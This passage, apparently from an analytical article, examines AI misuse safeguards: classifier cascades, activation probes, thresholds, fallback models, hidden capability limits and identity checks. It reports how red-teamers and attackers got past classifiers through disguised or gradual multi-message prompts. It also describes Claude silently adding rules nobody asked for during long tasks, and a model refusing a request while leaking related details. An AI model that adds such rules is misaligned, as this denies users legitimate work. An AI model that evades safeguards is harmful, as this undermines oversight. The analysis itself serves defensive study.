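For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, or a probability of about 0.66. The classifier's negative score lowers the result but does not outweigh the probe's positive score. Whether the system blocks the answer depends on the threshold.

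Anthropic ran this system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025, and the probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic. If the probe's own compute is counted as zero, the formula gives 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433 units. Combined with the earlier 5.4-fold saving, this means the system uses about one-fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute.

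Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, including their own rebuilt version of the 2025 system:

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
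| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the most convincing result. The 40-fold figure is relative to the design that needs the most computing, but the reduction from the 2025 design is still about 29-fold. Anthropic puts the total extra computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

Most of the reduction in refusals came before the new architecture. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but its rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The average over all traffic is a poor guide to how often biologists are refused, because their questions are much more likely to trigger the probe.

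The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which they found after 30 hours. At the rate for the 2025 design, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities. If discoveries were independent, that rate would still produce one or none by chance about one time in nine. Anthropic replaced half of the questions and raised the rewards between campaigns, so the rows in the table are not strictly comparable.

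A system can survive a bounty programme and still be vulnerable to experts. Participants in the programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but specialists outside it found one using automated tools and considerable effort.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks a conversation's topic, while Anthropic's probe looks for signs of harm from the start. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), a fast classifier checks whether the conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a language model trained to reason about OpenAI's rules decides whether the answer falls into a prohibited category and blocks it if necessary.

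A topic filter, like a ban on a whole subject, should be hard to fool with a false purpose, because weapons work presented as vaccine research still counts as biology and reaches the stronger monitor. But at a pharmaceutical company, nearly every conversation might count as biology, which would push the escalation rate close to 1 and remove most of the saving. If a user disguises the topic itself, the conversation may never reach the stronger monitor.

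For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations. When they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. If the alarm is false, the user waits briefly instead of being refused. OpenAI introduced these classifiers with GPT-5.6 and has to train them separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

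In an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol. The test counted evasive answers as refusals, so Astra gave substantive answers to the other 17.1% of requests that SecureBio wanted blocked. The results reflect the model's own training as well as the monitors.

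### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google's researchers built probes to screen cybersecurity requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that designs effective on short prompts could fail almost completely on long ones. A user might submit several software projects, close to a million tokens, with one harmful request among them. If a probe averages its scores over the entire prompt, the harmful request has almost no effect on the average.

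Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves this but creates another problem, because a long harmless prompt offers more chances for some token to score high by accident. The researchers' preferred probe averages over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most, and then takes the highest average. These were the error rates on some of their tests:

| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful long prompts missed | Gradual multi-message attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
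|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of whole prompt | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe using highest scores | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Preferred probe, ten-token windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The preferred probe handles long prompts well even though the team trained it only on short ones. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much. But every detector in the table missed many of the attacks that built up over several messages or that another model had disguised, and the probes missed more than Gemini did. Google's researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

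They also built a cascade, with a different rule from Anthropic's. It lets a request through if the probe score is very low, flags it immediately if the score is very high, and sends it to Gemini only if the score is in between. One such cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a developer more worried about attacks might prefer a different setting. The margins of error for most of the options also overlapped.

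These probes read only what the user sends, and the paper leaves monitoring of answers to future work.

### Finding the harmful step in an agent's work

The systems described so far mostly judge a request or a whole exchange. This approach is poorly suited to an agent, a model that carries out a long task by running commands and reading the results. An agent may take one harmful step among hundreds of harmless ones, and a label for the whole conversation doesn't identify the step a probe should recognise.

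In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tackled this problem for Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection AI. They divided recorded agent sessions into short sections, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each section separately. When Beam refuses a harmful request, only the request counts as harmful, so the probe's score should rise during the request and fall in time for the refusal to go through.

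Their probe also carries a small memory from token to token, so its score reflects earlier messages as well as the current one. They set it to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of harmful sections, while Kimi K3, a separate language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. With 64 people using Beam at once, the probe slowed Beam's output by only 0.6%, though it needed an extra processor.

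This suggests that a probe need not be less accurate than a full language model, but the test was easier than real use in two ways. First, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56% when Alfano and colleagues replayed earlier attacks on Beam, but replayed attacks can't adapt to a new defence. Second, an attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point before the response ended, by which time an agent may already have run a harmful command.

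The accuracy figures also exclude the hardest cases, because they cover only labelled sections, and the researchers gave no label when the labelling model could not determine whether a section was harmful. In cybersecurity, these unclear cases include many that a developer most needs to classify correctly, such as authorised tests of a company's defences.

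## Setting the threshold and choosing what happens when a classifier fires

The developer must decide how high a classifier's score has to be before the system acts, and what the system should do. No threshold gets every case right, because an authorised test of a company's defences and a real intrusion can receive the same score.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both, the developer needs a better classifier.

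The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful request and F the cost of flagging a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

or, rearranged, when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should block any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 99,999 times as bad, the threshold falls to one chance in 100,000. A developer worried about a biological attack can therefore reasonably block requests that are almost certainly harmless.

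Nobody can reliably estimate M for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the formula won't produce an exact threshold. It does help identify what should move the threshold. M is small if an attacker could get the same answer from another model. F depends on what happens to the user after a flag, so a developer that replaces refusals with a milder response can flag more requests.

### Why most flags are false alarms

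Harmful exchanges are so rare that even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 100 million exchanges are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 50,000 | about 99,949,900 | 99,999,900 |

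The classifier raises about 50,000 false alarms for 95 true ones, so only one flag in 527 comes from a harmful exchange. A company that closed accounts after a single flag would nearly always punish an innocent customer. One flag can justify little more than withholding an answer or checking the account's other activity.

On average, this classifier raises 526 false alarms for every harmful exchange it catches. That may be worthwhile if the harm is a biological weapon. But the average is a poor guide to whether the developer should make the classifier stricter. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 99 of the harmful exchanges and flag 0.5% of the harmless ones. The classifier would then raise 450,000 more false alarms to catch four more harmful exchanges, or about 112,500 for each additional one caught.

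### From one exchange to a whole session

An error rate that looks tiny for one exchange can become large over a long session. If each harmless exchange has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 exchanges is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

For an agent that works through 1,000 exchanges, the chance is about 39%.

Real errors are not independent, because some people's work resembles restricted work much more than other people's does. Suppose all the false alarms fall on the 1% of users who are biologists, and that everyone uses the model equally. Biologists would get false alarms on 5% of their exchanges, and more than 99% of their 100-exchange sessions would contain at least one. Only about 1% of all users' sessions would contain a false alarm, which looks better than 4.9% even though the model would be almost unusable for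 biologists.

Errors can also repeat within a session. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on Fable cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Text that the user didn't write can therefore trigger a block. If the user then returns to Fable, the same text may trigger the classifier again because it is still part of the conversation.

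Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Converting this figure into an error rate per exchange would require knowing how long the sessions were and how many of the flags were false. If flags were independent, a 5% session rate would mean a flag rate of about 0.05% per exchange in sessions of 100 exchanges and about 0.5% in sessions of ten.

### The safety margin

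Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. It explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, which makes the company more confident that the classifier will catch everything harmful.

The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a weak jailbreak, one that makes a request look only slightly safer than it is. Such a jailbreak may get a harmful request past the classifier if there is no margin, but with a wide margin it only unlocks answers that were probably harmless anyway.

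For Fable 5, the company made the margin much larger than at any previous launch. The larger margin mostly burdened people whose ordinary work fell inside it, while people in other fields got the model sooner with little inconvenience.

### Narrowing Fable's biology block

Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology blocked, and the block also caught work that was hardly biology. Rob Patro, a genomics researcher, maintains salmon, a program that measures gene activity from sequencing data. On launch day, Patro asked Fable to plan a rewrite of salmon in a different programming language. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) reports that the system immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8 instead. The task was software engineering, so the most likely trigger was the amount of biology in the program's description.

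Some people at Anthropic also thought the safeguards were too strict. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, praised Claude Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

On 6 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier on its own services, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The change was meant to help patients, students and health professionals. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

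A company can cut false alarms by making its classifier more accurate or by accepting a smaller margin. Anthropic seems to have done both. It says the retrained classifier is better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones, and its diagram also shows the boundary moving closer to the dual-use requests. With a smaller margin, a disguise that would previously have gotten only harmless biology past the classifier might now get through something more useful to an attacker.

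The 85% figure can't settle whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. In the invented example above, a classifier that stopped catching harmful exchanges altogether would raise only 0.2% fewer flags. To find out whether misses rose, an outsider would need to know:

- what share of the same harmful requests the old and new classifiers each missed
- how often each missed dual-use research requests, such as those in virology
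- how both rates changed when testers disguised the requests
- how many requests the testers tried

Rare failures can easily go undetected in a small test. If a classifier misses none of 300 independent test requests, its true miss rate could still be about 1%.

Anthropic's August announcement gives none of these figures. The company says only that it verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Its September system card for the 5.1 models has a section on how much harmful cybersecurity activity the classifiers catch, but no equivalent section for biology. The announcement provides good evidence only that the new classifier is better for ordinary users, though it may well be better in every respect.

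Users complain about false alarms, but an attacker who gets a harmful answer has no reason to report it, so a developer that relies on complaints will hear almost entirely about false alarms. Misses can also go unnoticed inside the company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for cybersecurity professionals, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The disclosure led the company to revise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

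### The 60% cut in cybersecurity

Anthropic also relaxed its cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1. Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, while ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes a 60% reduction in false positives.

Cutting false positives by a given percentage reduces total interventions by a smaller percentage if the correct interventions remain. Suppose a group of users has ten interventions, of which eight are false positives and two are correct. Cutting the false positives by 60% leaves 3.2 of them on average, plus the two correct interventions. The total falls from 10 to 5.2, a reduction of 48%.

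Some of the improvement also came from changing the rule. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's rules restricted. Allowing these requests reduces the number of blocks even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders.

Anthropic's documents also differ in how they use the term "false positive". Its posts about Fable 5 used it for harmless requests that fall inside the safety margin. The Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", so a harmless request that Anthropic blocks on purpose may not count. The difference matters because Anthropic reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, even though it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, citing the model's greater hacking ability.

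For cybersecurity, unlike biology, Anthropic published evidence on misses as well as false alarms. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the ceiling of a test of how many harmful examples they flagged. Fable 5.1 blocked defensive coding work much less often than Fable 5, though more often than Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's looser safeguards missed some prohibited searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. The results suggest that Sonnet 5 users get fewer interruptions partly because the safeguards miss more.

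Both kinds of evidence have limits. Once a classifier gets the top score on a test, the test can't show whether a later version is better or slightly worse on harder cases. For its tests on searching for vulnerabilities, Anthropic took examples from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked up and had a language model label them, so the sample probably left out harmful requests that the probes missed.

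Anthropic's help page, which covers Fable 5.2 and the earlier versions, still warns of high fallback rates even for routine cybersecurity tasks. It lists biology, distillation and frontier language model development as the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026.

### Refusing, pausing, falling back or answering in part

When a classifier fires, the developer can respond in several ways, which differ in how much they burden honest users and how much they help dishonest ones.

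| Response | Cost to an honest user | What a dishonest user learns or gains |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Gets no answer | Learns that the request was blocked and can reword it |
| Paused conversation | Has to edit the message or choose another model before continuing | Learns the same as from a refusal |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Gets a less capable answer | Learns that the classifier fired, and gets whatever help the weaker model gives |
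| Safe partial answer | Gets general help but may lack an essential detail | Gets background information, with a less obvious sign of where the limit lies |

A refusal gives an attacker the least help with the task, but the attacker also learns from it that the wording failed, which is useful to someone prepared to try hundreds of others. When Anthropic tests its safeguards with an automated attacker, the attacker sees each block and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Developers who connect directly to Fable also receive the category of the refusal. An honest developer needs the category to fix a broken product, but an attacker can use it to work out which classifier to avoid.

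Pausing the conversation gives the user more control. If a Fable user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or sends it to a weaker model. This suits someone who would rather rephrase a question than accept a worse answer. It is a poor choice for an agent working overnight, because one false alarm could stall the task until morning.

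Anthropic prefers fallback for most flagged requests, and argued at Fable 5's launch that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal. That must be true for many questions. A student asking about cell division, for example, loses almost nothing when Opus replies. Fallback was much less useful to Patro, who had already used Opus to convert several other programs and wanted to see whether Fable could do better.

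The switch also affects later questions in Anthropic's apps, where the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. The notice at least shows which model wrote each answer, so a researcher comparing models can discard the affected results. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the flagged request.

With fallback, the system's safety depends on the weaker model. Anthropic argues that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, because its classifiers consistently pass such requests to Opus 4.8. The argument is strong if releasing Opus 4.8 was safe and the classifiers work.

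The argument is weaker in biology, where Fable now falls back to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable than Fable in biology and can't help a malicious user as much. But Opus 5 slightly outscored Mythos 5.1 on parts of the virus-shell test. That is one narrow task, and Opus 5 may be much weaker on the others that matter. Still, a lower overall ranking doesn't guarantee that a fallback model is weaker at every restricted task, so a developer needs to test it on those tasks.

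A safe partial answer is meant to help with the legitimate part of a request and leave out the dangerous part. OpenAI calls its version safe completions and introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. The training rewards the model for being as helpful as possible within OpenAI's safety rules, rather than teaching it to either help fully or refuse. Someone asking about a poison might learn its symptoms and how to get treatment, but not how to prepare it.

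This approach works best when the dangerous detail is easy to separate from the rest. It also relies heavily on the main model's judgement, because a classifier can block an answer but can't write a safer one. Partial answers can go wrong. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 without its additional safeguards, the model sometimes refused the explicit request but then gave closely related practical details. In one case, it declined to give the dose for an injection but described specific ways to make the injection safer. Anthropic's graders were deliberately strict, and many of the answers they marked as harmful discouraged drug use. Some readers would consider such advice sensible harm reduction.

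Anthropic blocks attempts to extract Fable's private reasoning, with no fallback to a weaker model. A weaker model could not help because the user wants Fable's own reasoning.

Developers can also make repeated attempts more expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything, including those blocked by the biology classifier, and says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 200,000 tokens would cost $2. A well-funded attacker could easily afford that, and a biologist whose legitimate request was blocked by mistake would also have to pay it. Anthropic limits these mistaken charges by billing only for blocks in the categories where it says false positives are rarest.

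### Hidden limits on AI development work

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that did not tell users when it fired. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, drew attention to a passage about it in the original system card. When the system detected work on developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building training infrastructure, it would make Fable less effective rather than send the request to another model.

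Anthropic listed three ways to let Fable still answer the user, but less well than it could. It could alter the prompt the model received, adjust the model's internal activations to steer its behaviour, or apply a small set of additional trained parameters.

Anthropic said it restricted the work because it feared speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, and because using Claude to build competing models already broke its terms of service. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said it hid the restriction because people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

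An attacker who can't tell when a safeguard has fired will struggle to find wording that avoids it, so the developer needs a smaller safety margin. But an honest user who triggers the safeguard by mistake can't tell either, and might blame their own code, abandon a good idea or publish an unfair comparison between models. They also wouldn't know to report the error, so Anthropic would lose one of its main ways of checking that false positives were rare.

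The secrecy was probably least effective against the companies it was aimed at. Anthropic had described the practice in its 319-page system card, which rival laboratories were much more likely to have read than ordinary developers were. A rival could then test for the practice by giving the same tasks to several models.

The policy drew immediate criticism. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

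Howard's objection would apply to an open restriction as well as a hidden one, but others objected mainly to the secrecy. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considered it legitimate for Anthropic to keep others from using Fable to develop frontier models, even if the motive was partly commercial, but called hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

Anthropic kept the restriction but told Fortune on 10 June, the day after the launch, that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to describe the new arrangement. Willison welcomed the change but thought the company should have dropped the restriction altogether.

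Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible might mean more false positives for users while it refined the classifiers. Most honest users are probably still better off, even with a few more errors, because they can see and report them.

Anthropic had estimated that the hidden limits in its policy on AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic. This was a forecast of how much use the company would deliberately weaken. It is not comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifiers refused in its December 2025 trial, because that rate was measured and covers a different subject. Neither figure is a false positive rate, because both can include requests that the company meant to restrict.

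The limits could also affect particular customers much more than the small percentage suggests. According to the system card passage Mowshowitz quotes, the affected traffic would be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic and all the affected traffic came from that group, at least 30% of the group's requests would have received weakened answers. AI developers probably send far more traffic than the average customer, so the real share would be lower, but it could still be large enough to disrupt their work.

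The suspicion lasted much longer than the policy. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes how users again accused Claude of sabotaging their work in November 2026. Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is in use. Arbus added that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, including work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. This left the model about as capable in those areas as Opus 5.5.

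A limit imposed in training is not a runtime safeguard. It can't produce a false positive, but users get no notice when it affects an answer, and it presumably applies to vetted users of Mythos 5.2 too.

Arbus attributed some of the complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task. One complaint came from Jake Kozloski, the founder of a dating company, who said Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences. His account, if accurate, fits Arbus's explanation and does not show that Anthropic intended the result. But Anthropic had openly described hidden interference five months earlier, and Arbus noted that screenshots of the outdated system card were circulating again alongside the new complaints.

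## Verifying who the user is

Defenders and attackers can send identical requests, so providers have begun to consider the sender of a request as well as its content. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced a trial programme that gives users more help with cybersecurity based on their identity and other evidence that the company can trust them.

### What a passport and a selfie can settle

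Suppose the engineer whose request for an exploit was blocked applies for fewer restrictions and submits a passport and a selfie. The provider wants to answer four questions, and these documents help with only two.

| Question | What the passport and selfie show | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a real person or organisation? | A real person, if the document and face are genuine | Business registration, for an organisation |
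| Is the person at the keyboard the one who passed the check? | Yes, but only during the check | Hardware keys and short-lived credentials |
| Is the work authorised? | Nothing | Permission from whoever owns the system |
| Is the intent good? | Nothing | Behaviour over time, though this is weak evidence |

An identity check may still discourage misuse, because a user who has given a real name has more to lose and can't return so easily after a ban. But a criminal could pass the check and also show a record of legitimate work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted over eight months, describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies. The attacker had also broken into both companies and extorted them.

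Intent is even harder to judge in biology. The same report describes a researcher with a credible institutional background who used Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. That work could help scientists recognise a pandemic strain early, or help someone create one. Anthropic doesn't claim the researcher meant harm, and concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical areas. Even the user may not know what the work is for. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

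### How Anthropic and OpenAI check identity

Both companies use Persona, an identity verification firm. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks individuals for a physical, government-issued photo ID, and sometimes for a live selfie to compare with it. Anthropic rejects photocopies, digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

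Anthropic tells organisations applying to its cybersecurity programme to use an email address at their own domain if they have one. Such an address is good evidence that the applicant is connected to the company, but junior employees have these addresses too. Anthropic therefore accepts applications only from an owner or administrator of the organisation's account.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes similar requirements. OpenAI may compare a company's details with official registration or tax records, screen it for legal and other risks, and ask for proof that the applicant can act for it. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. The rule was looser in April 2025, when one ID could verify a new organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. Companies that want OpenAI's cybersecurity access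 may also have to complete a "Know Your Business" check by Persona, after which OpenAI decides whether they are suitable, as OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains. (Daybreak is the programme's current name.)

These checks show that an organisation exists, but not that it is allowed to test a particular system. The providers rely mostly on the customer's word for that. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams that want its more permissive access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that customers own or have explicit permission to test.

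Most users of ordinary models never have to show ID. Anthropic asks for it when people want certain capabilities, during routine checks, and when it sees signs of abuse such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country. Accounts that fail a check prompted by suspected abuse lose access. Checking selectively spares most honest users, but it works only if Anthropic notices the abuse. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian (2026) reports using Claude from mainland China through a connection in Singapore without triggering an ID check.

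### Missing error rates

Neither company's guidance gives the rates at which its document and face checks accept a forgery or the wrong face, or reject a genuine applicant. Outsiders would need these rates broken down by country and type of document, because a check that works well for American passports might work badly for identity cards from smaller countries.

They would also need to know how many attempts applicants get. If a fake has a 5% chance of passing and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

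1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A low error rate per attempt gives little protection if a forger can keep submitting different fakes, although a system that rejects a forged passport once will probably reject the same one again. Anthropic allows several attempts at verification. OpenAI allows retries in some cases and warns that trying to verify several accounts may lead to a block.

OpenAI won't explain individual decisions, and its support staff can't overturn them. Withholding the reasons keeps forgers from learning which detail gave them away, but it also keeps honest applicants from learning why they were rejected. In a forum post, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had held cybersecurity access since April described completing Persona's check on a new account and then being told that their identity "couldn't be verified" or the account was ineligible.

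OpenAI acknowledges in its troubleshooting guide that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual users, who then had to reapply. The guide doesn't give the number of users affected or explain the fault.

### Protecting each login

An identity check in March is weak evidence of who is using the account in June. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the initial proof of identity from the protection of later logins, which a hardware security key provides.

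A hardware key is a small device containing a secret code that never leaves it. At each login, the website sends a random challenge, the device signs it, and the website checks the signature. The device signs only for the website where the user registered it, so a fake login page can't collect anything that works on the real one.

OpenAI first planned to make members of its cybersecurity programme replace their passwords with hardware keys or passkeys by 1 June 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key*. Passkeys are login credentials that a phone or computer can also store. OpenAI later announced that individual members would need a hardware key from 1 September, and its help pages gave existing members until 1 October. OpenAI requires two secure ways to sign in, including at least one hardware key. A passkey stored on a phone or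 in a password manager doesn't count as a hardware key, because OpenAI wants a credential that nobody can copy to another device.

Account recovery has to be equally strict, or an attacker could get in by pretending to have lost the key. OpenAI disables recovery by email and text message, and makes users who start recovery with a saved code wait 48 hours. Its support staff can't bypass these rules, so someone who loses every key and code may lose the account for good. Members who lose access because they turned off the extra security must verify their identity again, which makes sense because someone else could have taken over the account in the meantime.

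A hardware key protects the login but not the session that follows. After login, the service issues a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user signed in. Gizmodo's *There’s a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* explains that anyone who copies the token can use the account without the password or the second login step. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that requiring the hardware key on every request would close this gap but would also prevent software from running unattended.

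### Protecting programs that use the model

Programs usually identify themselves with an API key, a long string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Anthropic requires members of Defense Access, the basic tier of its cybersecurity programme, to replace these keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting static or long-lived keys from them and will require a login method that resists phishing, such as a hardware key. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which the service that runs the program confirms its identity and the program receives a temporary credential.

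Shorter credential lifetimes limit the damage from a theft. If a thief copies a seven-day key at a random moment, it will work for another three and a half days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour credential. In one case in Anthropic's misuse report, criminals used a single stolen key for about three weeks. With a seven-day limit, they would have needed at least three keys.

Giving credentials short lifetimes may do little to stop a thief who still has access to the victim's computer. Anthropic found malicious software that kept collecting new credentials after victims had reset the old ones. Short lifetimes work best against a single leak, such as a key that a programmer publishes by accident. For GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialised cybersecurity model, OpenAI by default accepts requests from programs only if they come from internet addresses on an approved list. A thief with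 a valid key would then have to send requests through the victim's network.

### Stolen, rented and false accounts

Attackers who steal an account benefit from its owner's good reputation. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told Axios that criminals have traded stolen ChatGPT logins since the product became popular in late 2022 (*AI accounts become the new attack surface*, 2026). Anthropic describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, switching between them to blend in with the owners' traffic. Verifying the owners more carefully would not have exposed the hacker.

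An attacker can also steal the result of an identity check. One group that Anthropic investigated sent victims to imitation verification websites that relayed everything to the real ones. The victims showed their own documents, and the group captured the approved sessions. Anthropic doesn't identify the services involved. A live selfie can't prevent this, because the right person is in front of the camera. A hardware key that the victim had already registered would help, since it wouldn't sign for the imitation site.

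Identity checks don't solve the problem of rented accounts, because the documents and the face are genuine and the owner is cooperating. Qian, who studies the Chinese market for access to American models, reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to complete the checks. Qian's evidence comes from informal conversations and desk research, so it can't show how common the practice is. Hardware keys don't solve the problem either, because the owner can hand over the key too.

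The cost of renting identities matters more to someone who needs thousands of them than to someone who needs one. Qian cites a black market where iris scans for Worldcoin, which uses them to prove that people are real, sold for less than $30. If a verified Claude account cost $30 and each person could verify only one, a network of 20,000 accounts would cost $600,000. Identity checks should therefore do more to reduce mass resale than to stop a single determined attacker.

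Mass resale is a real problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic looked for accounts that shared payment methods or sent synchronized requests. It also tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which the fraudsters exploited most.

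Banning accounts one at a time does little to stop networks of linked accounts. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts. A platform that served virologists in unsupported countries returned within days of a ban and later used accounts under new names. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban them together. Nearly all of the cases in its September report involved models other than Fable and Mythos, so they are better evidence about ordinary sign-up than about checks for restricted access.

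### Insiders with good credentials

The best-documented failure of restricted access involved an insider. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat group reached Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The group combined the access of one member, an Anthropic contractor, with leaked information about Anthropic's practices to guess where the model was. They reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

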